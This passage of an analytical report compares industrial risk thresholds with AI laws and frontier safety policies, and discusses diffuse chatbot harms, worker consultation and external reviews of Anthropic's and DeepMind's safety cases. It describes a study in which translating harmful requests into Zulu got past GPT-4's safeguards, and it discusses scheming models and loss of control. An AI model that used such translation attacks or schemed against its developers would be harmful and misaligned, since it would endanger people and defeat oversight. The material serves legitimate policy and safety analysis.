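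Residents of buildings below the 18-metre line have some protection. Every block of flats needs a fire risk assessment, and new blocks of 11 metres or more need sprinklers. In July 2026 the government announced money to fix unsafe cladding on residential buildings under 11 metres, according to BCLP's *Building safety* (2026). Officials evidently accept that some buildings well below 18 metres are dangerous.

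The law firm Forsters writes in *Grenfell Tower Inquiry* that the review's outcome contrasts starkly with the Inquiry's view, and it thinks the government chose practicality. The UK government's *Progress report September 2026* (2026) lists the recommendation as "complete", which is accurate because the Inquiry had asked only for a review. The regulator has promised to reconsider the evidence at least once a year.

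### One person's risk and everyone's

Individual risk is the chance that a particular person dies from an activity in a year. Societal risk, in HSE's usual sense, is the chance that one accident kills many people. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) gives guidelines for both. It treats a yearly risk of death as unacceptable above 1 in 1,000 for most workers and above 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them. HSE regards a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between those levels, a company has to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

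For a major industrial site, HSE adds that an accident killing 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. Suppose 5,000 people live around a chemical plant. Once in 4,000 years, on average, a gas cloud drifts over one street and kills 50 of them, and the wind is equally likely to carry it to any street. Each resident's yearly risk is:

(50 / 5,000) × (1 / 4,000) = 1 in 400,000

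This is 40 times below the limit for the public, so the plant would pass a check on individual risk. It would still fail the criterion for large accidents.

HSE based the figure of 1 in 5,000 on a political decision about the industrial sites at Canvey Island, on the Thames. Parliament discussed the risk there, and ministers decided that, after improvements, it was just tolerable. HSE warns that the criterion may not suit very different dangers, such as a crush at a sports stadium, so applying it to a chatbot is only an analogy.

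HSE also recognises that an activity may pose a low average risk to each person, yet an unacceptable total risk across the population. In the late 1990s, for example, domestic gas killed about 1 person in 1,510,000 each year, which is within the broadly acceptable range. Among Great Britain's roughly 57 million people, that meant about 38 deaths a year, mostly in separate homes. HSE still took enforcement action, because some landlords were skipping cheap safety checks and putting their tenants, often young people, at above-average risk.

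Later advice to HSE's inspectors of chemical sites moved further towards counting total deaths. In its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, HSE noted that research had questioned giving extra mathematical weight to large accidents, and preferred to measure harm by the expected number of deaths. It also let inspectors judge vulnerability case by case and demand more of a company with a hospital, or many children or elderly people, nearby. This is easier than writing vulnerability into a legal definition used to classify thousands of buildings.

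### How much harm AI rules require

California changed the casualty threshold in SB 53 while the bill was going through the legislature. A July analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) describes a draft that counted risks of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The final act counts deaths and serious injuries together and sets the casualty threshold at more than 50 people.

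New York's law on frontier AI, the RAISE Act, originally set its threshold at 100 or more deaths, according to *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), a comparison of the New York and California acts by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. By April 2026 the legislature had amended the threshold to match California's, according to the firm's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Wiley, reports that the amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

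The table compares these definitions with those of the EU and three companies. The wording for Google DeepMind and for Anthropic's older policy comes from *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Anthropic has since replaced that policy, and OpenAI began rewriting its framework in August 2026.

| Rule or policy | Wording of the threshold | Must it be a single incident? | Kinds of harm or danger it covers |
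|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people", or over $1 billion in property damage | Yes | Help with weapons of mass destruction; cyberattacks or serious crimes without meaningful human oversight; a model evading control |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Same as California | Yes | Closely follows California |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | "negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights" or society as a whole, at scale | No | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation always; others if the company identifies them |
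| OpenAI, 2025 framework | "the death or grave injury of thousands of people", or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars | Not stated | Biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | "expected harm at severe scale" (from its weapons threshold) | Not stated | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, AI research, misalignment |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | Ability to help people with basic technical training "create/obtain and deploy CBRN weapons" | Not applicable, since it measures ability | Weapons and AI research, with cyber operations also under review |
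| Anthropic, 2026 proposals for governments | "significant death, injury, or damage", defined in line with SB 53 | Yes, if governments adopt SB 53's definition | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, automated research |

HSE and the two states all use the number 50. HSE pairs it with a frequency, so an operator can calculate whether a plant passes. The states give no frequency and use the test of whether a risk is "foreseeable and material", which leaves much more to the developer's judgment.

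The list of qualifying acts can matter more than the number of deaths. Suppose a chatbot tells a town's residents to shelter in a basement during a flood, and 60 of them drown. This single incident causes more than 50 deaths, but it would probably fall outside SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk because the chatbot did not help with a weapon, commit a crime or escape anyone's control. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) adds that the definition excludes risks from information that is already public and harm to which the model did not materially contribute.

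These rules do count smaller harms for some purposes. Under Anthropic's proposals, a developer would have to report a loss of control that injured one person. The EU's Code of Practice goes further by requiring companies that sign it to report a death to the AI Office within ten days if they have good reason to suspect that their model led to it, even indirectly. The Code also gives public mental health as an example of a risk to consider when identifying systemic risks. Of the definitions in the table, the EU's leaves the most room for harm that happens to one person at a time, though companies have considerable discretion over whether to treat such harm as systemic.

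### Eight hundred deaths, one at a time

OpenAI said in October 2025 that about 800 million people used ChatGPT each week. Suppose a chatbot with that many users raises each user's yearly risk of death by one in a million, perhaps through bad medical advice or by deepening somebody's despair. The risk is invented, but the arithmetic is simple:

800,000,000 × (1 / 1,000,000) = 800 expected deaths a year

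Each user's added risk is at the edge of what HSE calls broadly acceptable. If the users die separately, no incident reaches 50 deaths, so none of the deaths count under SB 53. HSE would call an accident that kills 50 people intolerable at a single site if it happened more often than once in 5,000 years. At that frequency, the accident causes an average of 0.01 deaths a year. The chatbot would cause 80,000 times as many deaths, on average, without meeting SB 53's definition of a catastrophic risk.

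OpenAI's framework is less clear-cut. It mentions thousands of deaths without requiring them to happen together, and 800 deaths a year would pass 2,000 in the third year. Death is also irremediable, so these deaths could meet OpenAI's condition that a harm be immediate or irremediable. One could reasonably argue that the framework's definition covers them, but none of its tracked categories would lead OpenAI's staff to look for them.

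There are good reasons to treat 800 scattered deaths differently from 800 in one night. A single disaster can overwhelm hospitals, and a pandemic can keep growing after the first incident. When harm is scattered, a company also has time to notice a pattern and correct it, provided somebody is looking for one. These reasons justify handling the two separately, but not counting the scattered deaths as zero.

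The total also leaves out benefits. HSE notes that electricity kills people every year and saves many more by powering lights, lifts and life-support machines. A chatbot that persuades some users to see a doctor in time may prevent more deaths than it causes. A fair assessment would include estimates of both, and would cover whether the same people gain and lose, since saving a life in one group does not compensate a bereaved family in another.

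### What OpenAI's figures can show

OpenAI published estimates in October 2025 of how often signs of distress appear in ChatGPT conversations. In a given week, about 0.15 percent of users had conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent. The estimate for heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT was also about 0.15 percent, and the estimate for possible signs of psychosis or mania was about 0.07 percent. With 800 million weekly users, these come to roughly 1.2 million, 1.2 million and 560,000 people. The groups may overlap, and OpenAI warned that such rare conversations are hard to detect and measure.

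These signs do not show that ChatGPT harmed anyone. About 5 percent of American adults report serious thoughts of suicide in a given year, according to the US government's national survey, so many people would bring such thoughts to any service with 800 million users. Some may have told ChatGPT what they could not tell a relative, and then got help. The figures show how many people there are for whom a bad answer could matter a great deal.

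OpenAI also tested GPT-5 on difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. It judged that an updated version behaved as intended 91 percent of the time, up from 77 percent for the previous version. The remaining 9 percent can't be used to estimate how many of the 1.2 million people were harmed, because OpenAI chose the conversations for their difficulty and a poor answer does not necessarily cause injury.

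Detecting 800 extra deaths in public statistics would be very hard. At the worldwide suicide rate of about 9 per 100,000, some 72,000 of 800 million people would die by suicide in a year without any effect from a chatbot. If all 800 extra deaths were suicides, the total would rise by about 1 percent, and national rates often change by more than that from one year to the next.

An experiment can give better evidence of cause and effect. In a four-week trial reported in 2025, researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI randomly assigned 981 people to use a chatbot by text or voice and to have different kinds of conversation. People who chose to use the chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it at the end. But the researchers did not assign the amount of use, so loneliness may have caused the heavier use. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so it could not show whether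 using one was better or worse than not using one. The trial was also far too small and short to measure a risk of one in a million.

The evidence therefore supports concern about heavy and vulnerable users, but not any particular estimate of the number of deaths. Developers could learn more by introducing a safeguard for randomly chosen users first and comparing their outcomes with everyone else's.

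### People who never use the system

A chatbot can affect people who never use it. In August 2025, a man in Connecticut killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Her estate sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced his delusion that she was part of a conspiracy against him. This allegation is not a finding, but if it is correct, a study of how ChatGPT affects its users would have left out Adams's death.

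Outsiders can also be harmed on a very large scale without anyone dying. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated in January 2026 that xAI's chatbot Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days. Many were made from photographs of real women who had not consented. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists malicious use, such as biological and cyber weapons, and loss of control in its summary of xAI's policy. Counting only deaths and property damage would miss the harm to the people in the photographs.

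An assessment could set a stricter limit on risk to bystanders than to users, as HSE does for the public compared with workers. Workers accept some danger in exchange for wages, but a family living next to the plant is exposed to it without being paid. Similarly, a chatbot's user can stop using it, but Adams could not have ended her son's conversations. SB 53 does count bystanders, but on the same terms as users.

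The existing assessments can therefore miss small harms to people outside a chatbot conversation. Catastrophic-risk documents cover harm to these people, but only from large accidents. Tests of how a chatbot answers a distressed person check for small harms, but mainly to that person.

### Languages that testers seldom try

An average can hide the higher risk to one group of users, as it did for the tenants with unsafe gas heaters. Suppose 2 percent of the chatbot's 800 million users write in languages the developer barely tested, and their yearly risk is 20 in a million instead of 1 in a million.

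| Users | Number | Yearly risk of death | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-tested languages | 784 million | 1 in a million | 784 |
| Poorly tested languages | 16 million | 20 in a million | 320 |
| All users | 800 million | 1.38 in a million | 1,104 |

The average risk is still close to one in a million, but 29 percent of the deaths occur among 2 percent of the users. Those users face a risk of 1 in 50,000, which is high enough under HSE's guidelines that a company would have to show it had done everything reasonably practicable to reduce it.

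Safeguards that worked in one language have failed in another. In 2023, Yong, Menghini and Bach at Brown University gave OpenAI's GPT-4 a set of 520 harmful requests. In English, fewer than 1 percent got a harmful answer. When the researchers translated the same requests into Zulu, 53 percent did, and trying several little-tested languages raised the figure to 79 percent. Testing in English was therefore a poor guide to how the model would behave in Zulu, but because the study was about misuse, it does not show that Zulu speakers themselves were harmed.

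GPT-4 is an old model, and its successors may do much better. A developer can show this only by publishing results for each language, including the number of conversations it tested. If a model gave 50 answers in Zulu without a failure, its failure rate could still be as high as about 6 percent by the rule the hospital applied to its 5,000 questions.

### Whether other law covers smaller harms

Defenders of high thresholds reply that other laws already cover smaller harms. An injured person can sue the maker of a defective product, consumer agencies can act against deception, and medical regulators can inspect devices. On this view, a law on catastrophic risk should deal with accidents so large that no lawsuit could compensate for them.

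California offers some support for the argument for narrow scope, because it left the harms of companion chatbots out of SB 53 and addressed them in a separate law. The governor signed that law, SB 243, two weeks after SB 53 became law. It covers systems that can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. Operators must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and people injured by a violation can sue. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. But the number of referrals measures how often a company noticed a danger, and it may rise because the product became safer or because more users were in distress.

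Courts have been willing to hear claims about a single death. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which makes companion chatbots, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide in 2024. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed, including claims that the app's design was defective. The ruling showed that product liability law can apply to a chatbot, at least at an early stage of a case. The company and Google, another defendant, agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused the death.

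In August 2025, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI over his suicide. In November, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death, said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and argued that he had broken its terms of use. Such families typically face a dispute over causation. Civil courts generally ask whether the defendant more likely than not caused the harm. In the earlier example, the chatbot would have caused 800 of the 72,800 suicides among its users, or about 1 percent. None of the 800 families could meet that standard with statistics alone, even though the chatbot had caused each of the deaths.

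A family can still win with specific evidence, such as a transcript in which a chatbot encourages somebody to die. Lawsuits therefore work best for harms that leave clear evidence. They help much less when someone delays seeing a doctor after a chatbot's reassuring answer, because the person's relatives may never read the conversation. Lawsuits also come after the injury, although the prospect of paying damages gives a developer some reason to prevent the next one.

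Under medical law in both the United States and the EU, whether software counts as a medical device depends largely on the purpose its maker intends. A company that sells a general assistant may not have to satisfy a regulator, as the seller of a depression treatment must, even if millions of people treat the assistant as a therapist.

The defence is right that the law addresses small harms, and cases like Garcia's show that it can do so without a catastrophe statute. The defence is much less convincing about total harm, because each of these laws deals with a claim, a product or a reporting duty, and none requires a developer to estimate how many people its system harms in a year.

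### Tests outside the catastrophic-risk documents

Developers have begun to do some of this work voluntarily. In October 2025, OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to its standard pre-release model tests, which already covered suicide and self-harm. Anthropic reported in December 2025 that Claude Opus 4.5 had responded appropriately in 86 percent of longer test conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 56 percent for the older Opus 4.1.

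Two of the twelve company policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* also cover illegal discrimination, which usually harms people one at a time. Cohere, which sells models to businesses, includes outputs that lead to illegal discrimination, and the chipmaker Nvidia includes unlawful discrimination at scale. A company can therefore include such harms in its frontier safety policy.

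The tests are an improvement, because a model that handles these conversations better is likely to hurt fewer people. But they measure only the model's answers, and in their announcements neither OpenAI nor Anthropic set a score that would stop a release. Estimating total harm would require linking conversations to what happened to people afterwards. Developers hold the conversations, but the records of outcomes are with hospitals and coroners, and linking them would require strict privacy protections. Without that link, a developer cannot tell whether its chatbot causes 800 deaths a year, causes none, or prevents more than it causes.

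## Who sets the scope and who can challenge it

Suppose a coroner notices that several people died after a chatbot told them they did not need a doctor. The coroner could write to the developer, but the developer would decide whether to count such deaths in its next assessment. Workers on British oil platforms have a stronger right, because the law requires operators to consult the workers' representatives before finishing a safety case.

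### Consultation on oil platforms

In 1980, an official committee recommended a safety committee on every British offshore installation. Over almost eight years, the government held three meetings with unions and operators about the proposal and settled nothing, according to *Offshore Safety Management in the "New Era"* (Whyte, Tombs and Smith, 1995). Within days of the Piper Alpha disaster, the Department of Energy announced a system of elected safety representatives.

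Since the 1992 regulations, operators have had to consult these representatives when preparing a safety case. HSE's *Duty holder consultation with safety representatives in safety cases* explains that rules made in 2005 extended the duty to reviews and revisions. Operators must also summarise in the safety case how they consulted, but they do not have to accept any of the representatives' suggestions.

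HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) includes a survey of 1,102 workers, who filled in questionnaires on their way to the platforms. Seventy-two percent said the new safety case requirement made them more confident that somebody was managing the risks. But 19 percent of safety representatives seemed unaware that managers had to consult them, and relatively few regularly used any of their rights other than reading the safety case. Some had served only before 1993, which may explain part of this. The survey did not measure how often a worker's comment changed a safety case.

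At about the same time, Whyte and colleagues interviewed a small group of offshore workers, who described several consultations that changed nothing. At one meeting about a safety case, most of the workers wanted the lifeboats moved. Managers replied that the document was finished and already going through approval. On another platform, an executive spent half an hour in the cinema explaining how the company prepared a safety case, then invited questions. The audience had not seen the document, and nobody asked a question.

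A third operator asked its workers about cutting the number of support vessels near the platform. The workers unanimously opposed the cuts because the vessels would rescue them if a helicopter came down in the sea or somebody fell while working over the side. The operator answered that fewer vessels meant fewer collisions. Safety representatives replied that collisions were a minor danger compared with the others, but the operator made the cuts anyway. It may have been right about collisions, but the workers wanted it to weigh the reduction in collisions against the lives the vessels might save.

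Whyte and colleagues also heard one success story. A group of drillers, who knew better than their manager how tired they were, said they could not work safely after two weeks offshore. Their representative persuaded the manager to exempt them from a new three-week shift.

Everyone interviewed agreed that fear of reprisal kept representatives from raising some issues, usually those that might slow production. One representative objected when a manager lifted heavy equipment with winches designed for carrying people. The manager told him to "stick it or quit". The representative asked for a transfer and lost his job days later. Barrell (1992), who led HSE's offshore division, describes a 1992 act that made it legally unfair to dismiss offshore safety representatives for doing their job. One interviewee pointed out that this protection only takes effect after the dismissal.

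This was a pilot study, and its researchers favoured a larger role for trade unions, so it cannot show how common such treatment was. SHP, a safety magazine, reported that a later inspection programme found general compliance with the rules on representatives. However, an operator can comply by holding a meeting that changes nothing. OEUK, the industry's trade body, admits in *Safety Case Workforce Involvement* that workforce reviews "can often be superficial", although it believes that real involvement produces a better safety case.

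### What a regulator can refuse

By 31 March 1995, HSE had sent operators 13 notes about problems they had to fix before their safety cases could be accepted and 575 about problems that might prevent acceptance. Eight months later, operators would need an accepted safety case to keep running. In a limited sample, about 10 percent of notes led to new equipment or significant changes in management. The rest led to a clearer explanation or more information. If the same rate held for all 588 notes, about 59 led to such changes in equipment or management.

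Some of the changes were substantial. One owner withdrew its safety case and stopped offering the drilling rig for work in Britain after HSE found that it had not shown the risks to be tolerable. Another had to search for more hazards and redo its calculations, so HSE's challenge changed the assessment as well as the equipment. A third promised more heat protection for the route to its lifeboats. The workers who wanted their lifeboats moved may have been asking for something more expensive than insulating a corridor, but they also lacked HSE's power to withhold permission to operate.

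The notes probably understate HSE's influence, because operators who expected scrutiny had a reason to fix problems before submitting anything. HSE itself makes this argument but could not measure the effect. HSE's power also doesn't guarantee a wide scope, since inspectors check safety cases against regulations that largely left out oil spills for more than 20 years.

Britain gives the public a role in assessing new reactor designs. The company proposing a design publishes its safety documents, without security-sensitive details, and has to answer comments. The nuclear and environmental regulators can read the exchange, and the Environment Agency also consults the public on its provisional findings before it decides. The regulators can refuse to approve a design. Commenters can question a reactor's cooling system or the waste the reactor would produce, but the assessment does not consider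 whether Britain should build reactors. There is little published evidence on how often comments have changed a design.

### Who can object to an AI assessment

AI developers face several kinds of review, but few of the reviewers can stop a release.

| Reviewer | Who decides what to examine | What the reviewer can do |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own staff | The company | Advise whoever approves the release |
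| An outside firm the company invites | The company and the firm, by agreement | Object, and publish if the contract allows |
| Britain's AI Security Institute | The institute and the developer, by agreement | Report problems, but not block a release |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | The trustees | Elect a majority of directors, who could stop a release |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The committee | Halt a release |
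| European Commission | The Commission | Restrict or withdraw a model in the EU |

OpenAI's committee has unusually broad formal authority. Under terms that Delaware's attorney general announced in October 2025, it can halt a release that the company's risk thresholds would permit. It could therefore act on a harm that OpenAI's framework leaves out. Anthropic's trustees have no financial stake in the company, but they choose their own successors, and a large enough majority of shareholders can change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. Neither body has to include anyone chosen by the people a model might harm.

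The law gives outsiders a few ways to raise concerns. Under the EU's AI Act, companies that build products on a general-purpose model can complain to the AI Office about the model's provider. California lets any member of the public report a critical safety incident, but only after it has happened. Nevada could sue over Yucca Mountain because Congress had told the EPA whose advice to follow. Someone who objects to the scope of a voluntary AI framework usually has no such law to cite.

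A single member of Congress can question an AI company but cannot compel it to answer. In August 2026, Representative Greg Casar asked OpenAI for the logs of its models' cybersecurity incidents. OpenAI replied on 31 August, and two days later Casar (2026) called the response insufficient because the company had not released the logs.

### Sixteen members of staff

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* is a detailed example of invited review. It examines the February 2026 report. Anthropic had concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff, because most of its tests had become too easy to measure the model's limits.

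The most important survey question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The most reassuring answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", which all 16 respondents could have chosen even if each thought the chance was 40 percent. METR wanted an option for a chance below 1 percent, or a space to write any figure.

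Five people initially gave alarming answers. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been thinking of a different or easier test or become more doubtful on reflection. It did not follow up with those who gave reassuring answers. If two people had misread the question and given answers that were too alarming, and two others had misread it and given answers that were too reassuring, this process would have corrected only the alarming ones.

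Anthropic wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five never directly said that it fell short. METR objected to this miscount in its original review and expected Anthropic to correct it. METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations and had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone.

METR also doubted that staff could judge the model's potential accurately. In its own 2025 trial, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20 percent faster, although it had slowed them down by 19 percent. That trial also had just 16 participants, but it timed them on 246 tasks.

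METR's other objections were to the scope of the argument. Anthropic had asked whether AI could fully automate research, but progress could speed up dangerously if AI ran all the experiments and people only chose the direction. Anthropic had also treated AI research as an early warning for other fields without justifying this. METR thought this was probably right but lacked the expertise in biology and cybersecurity to investigate it.

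METR agreed that the risk was very low but judged that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. METR instead relied on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field. Its review led to corrections in the report but gave no reason to change the rating.

The people who used the model at work served as the survey's experts. That is reasonable for a question about what the model can do, since they have seen it make mistakes that the public has not. But they also worked for the company that wanted the answer, and they read in the survey's introduction that it would help decide whether the model had reached a higher risk level. METR brought knowledge of how people misjudge AI, which the staff may not have had. Neither group could speak for everyone else on how much risk was acceptable.

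METR was also limited to what Anthropic had asked it to review, so even a flawless review would have missed the contractors without biological filters. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it didn't, and it removed no passages. It also let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people would probably have noticed if the review had never appeared. METR wants future agreements to limit the company's control to removing sensitive information.

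### The OpenAI dismissals

Outside reviewers depend on people inside a company to tell them where to look. OpenAI invited METR to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and Tomek Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI. METR published its report in late August 2026. About a month later, OpenAI dismissed Korbak and Mikita Balesni, who had both worked on the investigation, along with Jasmine Wang, a programme manager on the safety team.

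OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found that all three fired researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It also described a pattern of misconduct to Forlini (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026), but did not give specific reasons or link the dismissals to METR or the break-in.

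Korbak says OpenAI told him in person, not in writing, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang says OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. She says the company gave her that access for recruiting and its IT department never completed her request to remove it. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The researchers' joint letter adds that he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

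The public evidence does not settle who is right. OpenAI has good reason to control details that could help an attacker, and someone whose job is to talk to a reviewer can still share too much. Wang's account gives a reason unrelated to METR. But because OpenAI has not explained what the researchers did, its remaining staff may struggle to tell which conversations with a reviewer are safe. Forlini reports that the three fear OpenAI will use their dismissal to end its work with METR or restrict what outside auditors can see.

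California's SB 53 protects some safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people within their company. It does not list invited reviewers such as METR among those recipients. Companies could reduce the problem by agreeing in writing what their staff may tell a reviewer, and by telling the reviewer when they remove a staff contact. If a contact broke the rules, the company could then cite the relevant one.

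### Asking the public

Ziosi and colleagues cite proposals for involving the public in setting acceptable levels of AI risk, such as panels with several kinds of members. They also find that methods for involving affected people remain limited or underused. The better-known exercises at AI companies have asked people how a model should behave rather than how much risk it should be allowed to pose.

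In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 American adults to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. The sample roughly matched the population by age, gender, income and region. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. About half of the resulting ideas overlapped with Anthropic's own rules. A model trained on the public's rules showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's, and did about as well on tests of knowledge and mathematics. Anthropic later added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the rules for its commercial models.

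OpenAI ran a similar exercise in 2025, in which more than 1,000 people from several countries ranked chatbot answers. It compared their preferences with its written rules, then changed some of the rules and declined or postponed other changes.

These exercises suggest that people without technical training can produce usable rules, and that companies will adopt a few of them. But the companies chose the questions and decided which answers to accept. Neither exercise covered how many deaths should count as a catastrophe, and neither changed a risk limit. California's legislators did change a risk limit when they lowered SB 53's casualty threshold.

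### Expertise, secrecy, delay and who takes part

Technical staff would be right to object that most people cannot judge whether a model would help someone make a weapon, and a public vote on that question would be worthless. But company staff have no special authority to decide whether 50 deaths or several thousand should trigger stricter safeguards, or whether bystanders deserve more protection than users. Biological evidence cannot settle these questions, which are about legitimacy in Ulrich's sense. Many disputes include both kinds of question. On the platform with the support vessels, engineers could estimate the risk of collisions, but the workers were entitled to say that rescue from the sea belonged in the comparison.

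The need for secrecy is a stronger reason not to publish evidence than not to discuss risk limits. A panel can debate how much risk is acceptable without seeing a recipe for a pathogen, and reviewers bound by confidentiality can check the evidence. Somebody still has to make sure that the company withholds only what is dangerous to reveal, which is difficult if the company also controls the reviewers' access.

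Review also takes time. METR began its official review on 6 March 2026 and delivered it on 27 April, more than seven weeks later, when Opus 4.6 was already in public use. Waiting that long before every release would be expensive for a company that updates its models every few months. A public panel could avoid this delay by setting limits once a year for all the models released in that period. HSE handled its backlog by letting existing platforms operate while it assessed their safety cases, but some then ran for years before anyone accepted their safety arguments.

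The hardest objection to answer is that participants may not represent the people at risk. Offshore workers complained of "tame" representatives who raised only minor matters, and two trade unionists said managers had kept them from standing for election. Random selection prevents a company from choosing agreeable people, but it easily misses small groups. Even if all of the roughly 50,000 people on Anthropic's unfiltered feedback platforms had been American adults, a random sample of 1,000 American adults would have included, on average, about 0.2 of them. A majority might also accept a danger that falls almost entirely on other people. Developers therefore need to seek out groups such as contractors, as well as drawing a random sample.

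A developer could start by following the 2005 offshore rule and stating in each risk report whom it consulted. The platform workers who wanted their lifeboats moved were told only that they had asked too late, so the developer could also list the changes people asked for and explain each refusal.

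## Does boundary critique find more than an ordinary safety review?

Consulting more people takes time and money, so a developer might reasonably ask whether Ulrich's twelve questions reveal anything that a competent engineering review would miss. *Critical Systems Heuristics: a Systematic Review* (Hutcheson, Morton and Blair, 2023) covers 77 articles on the method. It describes projects in farming, health, education and other fields, but no trial comparing a team that used the questions with a similar team that didn't. One project, against violence in Colombian schools, has affected more than a million people, but its designers combined Ulrich's questions with other methods, so nobody can tell how much the questions contributed.

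The engineering evidence also lacks a comparison group. *Critical Requirements Engineering in Practice* (Duboc, McCord and colleagues, 2019) describes a single project that used the questions to explore what a device for elderly people living at home should do. The questions revealed unstated boundary judgments.

A published review of an AI safety case allows a rough comparison. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro was safe to use inside the company. The reviewers used an engineering method called Assurance 2.0 rather than Ulrich's twelve questions, so we can check which of those questions they had already dealt with.

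### How Assurance 2.0 works

The computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed Assurance 2.0. *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) explains that the writer of a safety case sets out claims, the arguments for them and the evidence. Reviewers then look for "defeaters", which are reasons to doubt a claim or a step in the argument. Suppose the hospital claims that a nurse will correct any dangerous answer from its chatbot within an hour. One defeater is that no nurse is on duty after 6 p.m. The hospital would have to refute it, change the claim or openly accept the remaining risk.

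The method's founding manifesto, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), presents this search as a remedy for confirmation bias. It also requires evidence to favour the claim over its opposite. One way to measure this compares two probabilities, where C is the claim and E is the evidence:

support = log (P(E if C is true) / P(E if C is false))

Suppose a safe chatbot would pass the hospital's test 95 percent of the time and a dangerous one 19 percent of the time. A pass is then five times as likely from a safe chatbot, and the support, which is the base-10 logarithm of that ratio, is 0.70. If a dangerous chatbot would instead pass 76 percent of the time, the ratio is only 1.25 and the support is 0.10, so a pass is very weak evidence that the chatbot is safe.

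The patients waiting on the telephone line don't affect either number, because the claim is about the chatbot's answers. The formula weighs evidence for a claim someone has already chosen. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) adds that the method leaves practitioners to set their own confidence thresholds, based on the system and the risks of deploying it. Ulrich would ask who gave them that authority.

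### What the reviewers found

Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the project for three months, roughly four person-months in total. Between them they knew about safety engineering, AI governance, machine learning and AI model testing, though some had never worked on a safety case. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end.

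DeepMind wrote a safety case to show that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Barrett and colleagues commend DeepMind for publishing the argument and its tests, and call the case unusually explicit for the field, but they had trouble working out what it covered.

The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had relied on the safety case when it decided to deploy the model or had written it as research. They separately suggested goals DeepMind might have had, 14 in all, including supporting a deployment decision, setting an industry standard and heading off regulation. The headline claim, that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", was also broader than the argument, which mostly discussed harm through scheming. A reader could not be sure whether harm from honest mistakes, or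 from a person misusing a scheming model, was in scope.

DeepMind did not define "severe harm" in the safety case or explain why it left out lesser harms. The reviewers needed a definition to continue, so they counted a single incident as severe if it caused losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties.

The safety case also did not describe the system's parts or how they interact. Its term "the AI model" could have meant the language model alone, or the language model with its memory, tools and safeguards. The reviewers wrote their own description, which had eleven components, including the developer who sets a task, the software that gives the model access to tools, and the person who approves its work. By their account, DeepMind tested only one of the eleven, the language model itself.

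The term "internal deployment" left an even larger gap. It could have meant use within Google DeepMind, which is a research laboratory, or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and products such as Search, Android and Chrome. A mistake in an Android update could affect far more people than a mistake in a laboratory's research code. DeepMind did not specify which teams would use the model, for what tasks or under what oversight.

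DeepMind meant the case to cover "immediate successors" of the model within four months, but gave no measurable condition that would end that coverage sooner. Barrett and colleagues point out that some of the abilities the model was supposed to lack would also make it more useful. DeepMind would therefore be trying to add them during those four months.

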